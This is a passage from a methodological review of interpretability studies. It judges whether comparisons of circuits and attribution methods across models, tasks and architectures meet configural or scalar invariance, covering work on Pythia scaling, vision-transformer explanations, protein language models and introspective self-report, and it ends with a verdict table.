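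They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does compare amounts between contexts, because it ranks the 12 differences by size. The ranking can't affect the p-value when all the differences have the same sign. For the result of 10 out of 12, it gives a p-value of 0.03, compared with about 0.04 from a sign test, which ignores the sizes.

One version of a method can have a higher average than another but win on fewer pairs. The standard version averages 0.04 higher than a version with a simpler optimiser, but it scores higher on only 5 of the 12 pairs. Neither result is strong enough to show which version is better. Benchmark papers should still report wins alongside averages, because counting wins doesn't require a common unit across pairs.

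Comparisons within one context can also be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task and model. The circuits came from four discovery methods on four tasks. They called a circuit better if it reproduced the full model's answers on more unseen prompts. (On Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead.) Depending on the method, the worse circuit got the better score on a common faithfulness measure based on KL divergence in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

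The choice of ablation made a large difference. In a separate experiment with edited versions of known circuits, the error rate on Greater-Than was 4.4% with activations from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. Geng and colleagues argue that patching the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it still works on unusual inputs. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference between circuits. But their test of behaviour also patches the rest of the model, so it isn't a neutral standard. With activations from other prompts, the preferred circuit in an edited pair was usually only a few percentage points worse than the other.

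The benchmark evaluates rankings, so these results provide little evidence about the Matryoshka scores themselves. The scores would be unsuitable for a scalar test. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every circuit unchanged, so a score of zero doesn't mean a component has no effect. Under plain gradient descent, the scores also always sum to zero, which would make average importance identical in every context.

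### Circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, were among the first to compare circuits over a whole training run. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing the pronoun that fits a name.

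They mainly claim that the algorithm and the types of component stay the same as models grow, even though the individual heads change. This claim requires only configural invariance. They checked for the expected types of head on IOI and Greater-Than with path patching, a version of activation patching that follows particular connections. On the other two tasks, the models relied mainly on MLP blocks, whose roles are harder to identify.

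Tigges and colleagues also report that the same types of head emerge at similar times. The heads that copy names on IOI, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every scale. They rescaled each model's curve over its own checkpoints, so the curves are enough to compare when a behaviour develops in different models, but not how strong it is. Trott's later study of previous-token heads supports the claim about timing.

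A type of head can still have different effects in two models. Tigges and colleagues found that one type suppresses the correct name in GPT-2 small but helps in Pythia because it suppresses the wrong name. However, Gupta and colleagues later studied suppressing heads in Pythia-410M that work against the correct name. The two studies selected heads differently, so even the sign of the effect may depend on which heads a researcher counts as the same type. The verdict for the main claim is "partly met".

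The claim that larger models have larger circuits requires a stronger condition, scalar invariance. The researchers defined a circuit as the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reached 80% of the full model's performance, and a fixed threshold treats equal scores as equally good. The threshold is probably fairest for IOI and pronouns, where performance is a logit difference. For the other two tasks, performance is a difference in probability, so the meaning of 80% depends on the model's confidence. In a two-way choice where the full model's logit difference is 4, a circuit needs a logit difference of only 2.05, or 51% of the original, to reach 80% of the probability difference. If the full model's logit difference is 2, the circuit needs 71% of it. A more confident model could therefore appear to have a smaller circuit.

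This problem may be minor in practice, since all the models except the smallest ended up with similar performance. But He and colleagues found that circuit size can also vary between seeds, so a difference between two model sizes would mean little unless it exceeded that variation. The comparison of circuit size counts as untested.

### Explanations of image classifiers

Image attribution methods usually score pixels instead of components, but comparing them raises the same problems. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ask whether findings about these methods on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, also hold for vision transformers, which divide it into patches and apply attention. They tested 13 methods on eight networks and measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computing time. They conclude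 that method rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to vision transformers.

Within each network, this compares methods under the same conditions. The rankings can be compared between networks only if the evaluation measures the same quality in each. Otherwise a method could rank higher on transformers just because the evaluation suits it better there.

The researchers found such a case with methods based on class activation maps, which highlight the regions that activate the network's last layers. These methods ranked first on convolutional networks and most transformers when the test was whether they pointed inside a box around the object. When the researchers used the object's exact outline instead, they found that most of this advantage came from the box test reaching its maximum score too easily.

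The benchmark also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, which can inflate the object's share of the total score, especially for an architecture whose maps have a high minimum.

The sample also has gaps. Seven of the eight networks are transformer variants and only one is convolutional. Two of the methods work on just one of the transformers, so its ranks are out of 13 and aren't directly comparable with ranks on the other networks, which are out of 11. The evidence that rankings differ is still useful, and Nishankar and colleagues deserve credit for exposing the weakness of the box test. The verdict is "partly met" for the rankings and "untested" for any comparison of amounts between architectures.

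### Comparing only unchanged predictions

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, study whether an attribution map stays the same when someone rotates, shifts, brightens, compresses or adds noise to an image. If the change to the image switches the network's prediction from cat to dog, the map should change too, so they compare maps only when the top prediction stays the same. They applied this rule to four attribution methods, four networks and three datasets, with about 70,000 images.

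Grad-CAM, a class activation method, was the most stable in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The filter depends only on the network's prediction, so every method was tested on the same images and the comparison needs no invariance across contexts. The comparison therefore meets the conditions for stability as the paper defines it. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its coarse 7-by-7 maps, which the authors note can absorb small changes. They also stress that a stable map can be consistently wrong.

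Comparisons between types of change are weaker because each type leaves a different set of images to analyze. On average, 34.5% of predictions stayed the same under added noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 0.1% did under a sideways shift. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that their comparison of geometric with photometric changes is mostly one of rotation with noise. Rotation lowered stability more than noise did for every method, which supports the direction of the result, but using only the images whose predictions survived both changes would make it more convincing. Even then, the top prediction could stay the same while its probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55, and they leave limiting such changes to later work. The comparison of rotation with noise is therefore rated "partly met".

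The composite score is also hard to interpret as an amount. It averages a measure of visual similarity, the overlap of the top 100 pixels, and a rank correlation rescaled so that a correlation of zero scores 0.5. Integrated gradients scores 0.60 on the rescaled correlation for ImageNet, which looks moderate but corresponds to an unscaled correlation of 0.21.

The paper also concludes that the choice of method affects stability more than the choice of network, but its numbers are inconsistent and don't establish this. On ImageNet, it reports Grad-CAM's lowest score for any network as 0.790 but its average over networks as 0.722, and an average can't be below the lowest value. The survival rates are also inconsistent, because the reported average for ImageNet is 63%, while even the highest rates for the five changes average only 41%.

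### Repeats in proteins

Protein language models predict missing amino acids, much as text models predict missing words. Many proteins contain a segment twice, sometimes with mutations. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from one such model, ESM-3, for three repeat-completion tasks: exact repeats in random sequences, exact repeats in natural proteins, and approximate repeats in natural proteins. ESM-3 was right at least 99% of the time on exact repeats and 79% of the time on approximate ones, and the researchers used only examples that it got right.

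They claim that the mechanism for approximate repeats includes the one for exact repeats. They measured how much the circuits overlap, how much of each circuit the others contain, and how well each circuit works on the other tasks, and repeated this with five samples of data. The approximate-repeat circuit worked at least as well on exact repeats as the circuits found for exact repeats, but those circuits worked less well than it did on approximate repeats.

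This is close to the decision rule for the configural test, with transfer in both directions and repeated samples. The researchers also divided each transfer score by the score of the target task's own circuit. This compares two circuits on the same data, so it doesn't matter that one task is harder.

However, the approximate-repeat circuit is larger, with about 17% of the model's components instead of 14%. This could explain why it transfers better, as in the study of rare and common tokens. Comparing circuits of equal size and adding an unrelated protein task as a control would help settle the question. The verdict is "partly met".

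Pomerants and colleagues also compare ESM-3 with a smaller model, ESM-C. They group heads by what they attend to and neurons by the amino acids that activate them, so they don't have to match individual components across the models. Both models seem to use a similar mechanism, but only ESM-3 had neurons that responded to amino acids known to disrupt helices. The researchers suggest that this may come from ESM-3's extra training on protein structure. They are right to be tentative, since the two models also differ in size and data.

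### Introspection in fine-tuned models

The strongest evidence comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which studies whether language models can accurately report their own preferences. The paper describes training Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, for example between washing machines. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers then asked the model to state those weights, which it had not been trained to do.

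An early checkpoint made good choices but reported its weights inaccurately, while a later one did both well. The researchers added an adapter, a small trainable module, to each checkpoint and trained it on a new character. This produced 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their weights.

They used a gradient method to score every part of each adapter, once for choosing and once for reporting, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36.

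The claim is that accurate reporters use more of the same components for both tasks. This is a configural claim, although it compares a degree of similarity between two groups. Doubling all the scores on one task doesn't change cosine similarity, so the two tasks don't need a common unit. But noise lowers cosine similarity, so if the scores for inaccurate reporters were noisier, their similarity would be lower even if their two tasks shared just as many components.

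Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested the scores with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in accurate reporters, so noisy scores alone can't easily explain the advantage. The attribution ranking doesn't account for all of it either, but the result fits the claim that the two tasks share weights.

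The researchers say that their method separates groups, not individuals. The spread within each group explains why, with standard deviations of 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both distributions were roughly normal, a randomly chosen inaccurate reporter would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen accurate one about 18% of the time. The researchers also limit their conclusion to adapters and simple linear preferences. Within those limits, the condition is met.

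### The verdicts together

| Study | Claim | Level needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | The new method beats earlier ones on the same task and model | None | Met |
| Arora and colleagues (a reading they don't propose) | Circuits for hard science are twice as good as those for subtraction | Scalar, plus a true zero | Failed |
| Tigges and colleagues | Models of different sizes use the same algorithm | Configural | Partly met |
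| Tigges and colleagues | Larger models have larger circuits | Scalar | Untested |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Rankings of methods change with the architecture | Configural | Partly met |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Grad-CAM is the most stable method in each setting | None | Met |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Rotation disturbs maps more than noise does | Scalar | Partly met |
| Pomerants and colleagues | The circuit for approximate repeats includes the one for exact repeats | Configural | Partly met |
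| Atkinson and colleagues | Accurate reporters share more components between tasks | Configural | Met, for groups |

The benchmark's public code and data would be a good starting point for a full test. The benchmark includes six tasks for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and so provides far more cases than GPT-2 small. An analyst could score the heads with four different methods on two of those tasks and fit the factor models. It would be best to start with heads alone, because Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods' results differed from theirs mainly for MLP blocks and much less for heads.
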